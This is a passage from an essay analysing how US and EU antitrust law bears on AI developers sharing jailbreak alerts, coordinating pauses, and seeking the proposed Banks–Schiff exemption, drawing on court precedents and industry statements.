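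This counts against a pause whose stated purpose is to stop companies from racing. The engineers also argued that competition itself was the danger, and the Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this through years of litigation that could end in triple damages.

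Developers have a better argument for narrow restrictions. The Court left room for professional rules that help competition to work, and customers may be more willing to buy AI models if they know that every developer repairs critical flaws quickly. That defence could cover an agreement to block a dangerous jailbreak for 72 hours, but it would be much harder to apply to a five-week halt in training.

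### How a competitor could misuse an alert

In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel won an important customer for its fuel cutoff, a device that stops a boiler from firing when the water gets too low. An executive at its much larger rival, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and his colleagues met the committee's chairman, and together they planned a letter asking the society about cutoffs with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then drafted the society's reply, which suggested that such devices were unsafe. The society sent the reply on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

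Hydrolevel sued and eventually went out of business. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable even though it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it. Its volunteers had appeared to speak for it, and it was in the best position to stop them.

The Frontier Model Forum would run a similar risk if it graded alerts or told members how to respond to them. Suppose an employee of A helps grade a jailbreak of B's model as critical in the week B launches the model, and A's sales team shows the grade to hospitals. B loses customers, and the Forum could be liable along with A. An alert body could reduce this risk by barring competitors' employees from grading the flaw, letting B see the evidence and reply, and banning members from using alerts in their marketing.

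An alert can be true and still mislead. In its letter, the society answered a real question about boiler safety that the questioners had framed to hurt one product. A could similarly report a real weakness in B's model without mentioning that its own model has the same weakness. The exchange could require the sender to run the same prompts on its own models and include the results.

Recipients can also misuse alerts. If A warns B about an unreleased model, B learns what A is building and perhaps how soon it will be ready.

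Companies have more freedom when they warn a government. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, asking officials to act against a competitor generally doesn't violate antitrust law, even if the motive is selfish, unless the request is a sham. Andy Jassy's conversation with the Treasury Secretary about Fable would probably have had this protection. Efforts to influence private standards bodies have less protection. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with 230 recruits to vote down a plastic rival, and the Supreme Court held that *Noerr* didn't protect them. A nervous company therefore has a reason to take its alert to the government instead of a private exchange, although the government's response may be much blunter, as it was in Anthropic's case.

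### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers joint action as well as information sharing, though press reports mostly describe it as an information-sharing measure.

One provision protects companies that exchange information or help each other with a listed security risk. A second protects agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, if the companies first notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The listed risks include help with biological, chemical or offensive cyber weapons, serious disruption of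 critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and unauthorised access that could lead to any of these.

A coordinated pause or an automatic block on a dangerous jailbreak could therefore qualify. The companies must notify the Justice Department but needn't wait for its approval, so they could send the notice and act within minutes. It is less clear whether they could send one notice for a standing rule and rely on it months later. A court might find that "any critical jailbreak" isn't a specific risk, in which case they would need to send a new notice for each alert.

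The exemption has limits that would matter in practice:

- The companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their purpose was something else. This could be difficult for distillation, because the copying they want to stop also costs them a great deal of money.
- A company that receives information must use it for security and have internal controls that limit other uses.
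- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop the action if the companies fail to prove their case, or if the action would probably increase the overall risk.
- The provision on sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, market allocation or boycotts.

The exclusion of boycotts doesn't apply to the second provision. A and B may therefore tell each other about a dangerous customer, but to agree to refuse him service, they would have to present the agreement as a limit on the "use" of AI and notify the Justice Department first. Congress probably wasn't thinking of individual customers when it used that word. A flag about an ordinary fraudster wouldn't qualify in any case, since fraud isn't on the list.

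The bill would remove one legal obstacle for companies that want to act together, but it wouldn't require any company to act on an alert.

It is unclear whether the exemption will become law. In mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations, which suggests that it may not have lasted. On 1 December lawmakers were still arguing over what the final defence bill should contain, with most of the attention on chip exports to China. Even if the exemption survives, it may be narrower than the one Banks and Schiff introduced.

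### Whether developers need an exemption

Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that he didn't think the companies needed a waiver. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Lehane compared the discussions to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. The comparison supports sharing safety information, but it supports joint restrictions less, because the FAA can ground aircraft without an agreement among the airlines.

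The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Several antitrust experts replied that existing law permits coordination against catastrophic risks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks developers have more freedom to coordinate than the debate suggests.

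The best evidence that companies feel constrained by antitrust law comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". This fits what is known of the Forum's channel, where members share indicators but have not announced a joint response. Both sources had a reason to stress the problem, since the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption and the article was written by people who work with an institute that advised on the bill. Even so, it's easy to believe that a company lawyer would tell an engineer not to contact a competitor.

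The two sides are partly talking about different things, since sharing information and agreeing to withhold models carry different legal risks. Sharing a jailbreak is very probably lawful now. In 2014 the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of information on cyber threats, and Congress made this a statutory exemption the next year. Agreeing to withhold models is legally much riskier, and neither Lehane's statement nor the 2014 policy covers it. The statute that protects joint research doesn't cover it either, because it excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead notes.

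Opponents worry that an exemption would help the biggest companies more than the public. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, since both can keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts in Congress. By October, the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

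Their worry is reasonable, because the six companies in the Forum's pilot could agree on a safety test that an open-model developer can't pass. The requirement to notify the Justice Department would help officials spot this. But the bill keeps those notices from the public, so the developer might never see what the companies had told the government.

The agencies could settle some of the uncertainty without Congress. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety specifically. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidance even though he dislikes an exemption. Just Security points out that guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The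 agencies had issued none on AI security by August.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan. ProMarket argues that consulting the regulator would help to keep such collaboration lawful. These reviews often take months, so companies couldn't get one for a joint response improvised during an attack, but they could have an automatic rule reviewed in advance. The Department's answer would state only its own intentions, so a competitor could still sue.

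### Competition law in Europe

An American exemption wouldn't protect the same agreement in the EU. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But such an agreement is still lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets these conditions, and the Commission may later disagree.

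In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement in which the makers of most washing machines sold in Europe promised to stop producing the least energy-efficient ones. Consumers lost some cheap models, but they saved on electricity and everyone gained from less pollution. AI developers could cite this precedent and argue that withdrawing a dangerous function also benefits people who never use it. They would have to show that the restriction was necessary, and a block that ended when B's model passed the test would be easier to defend than one with no end date.
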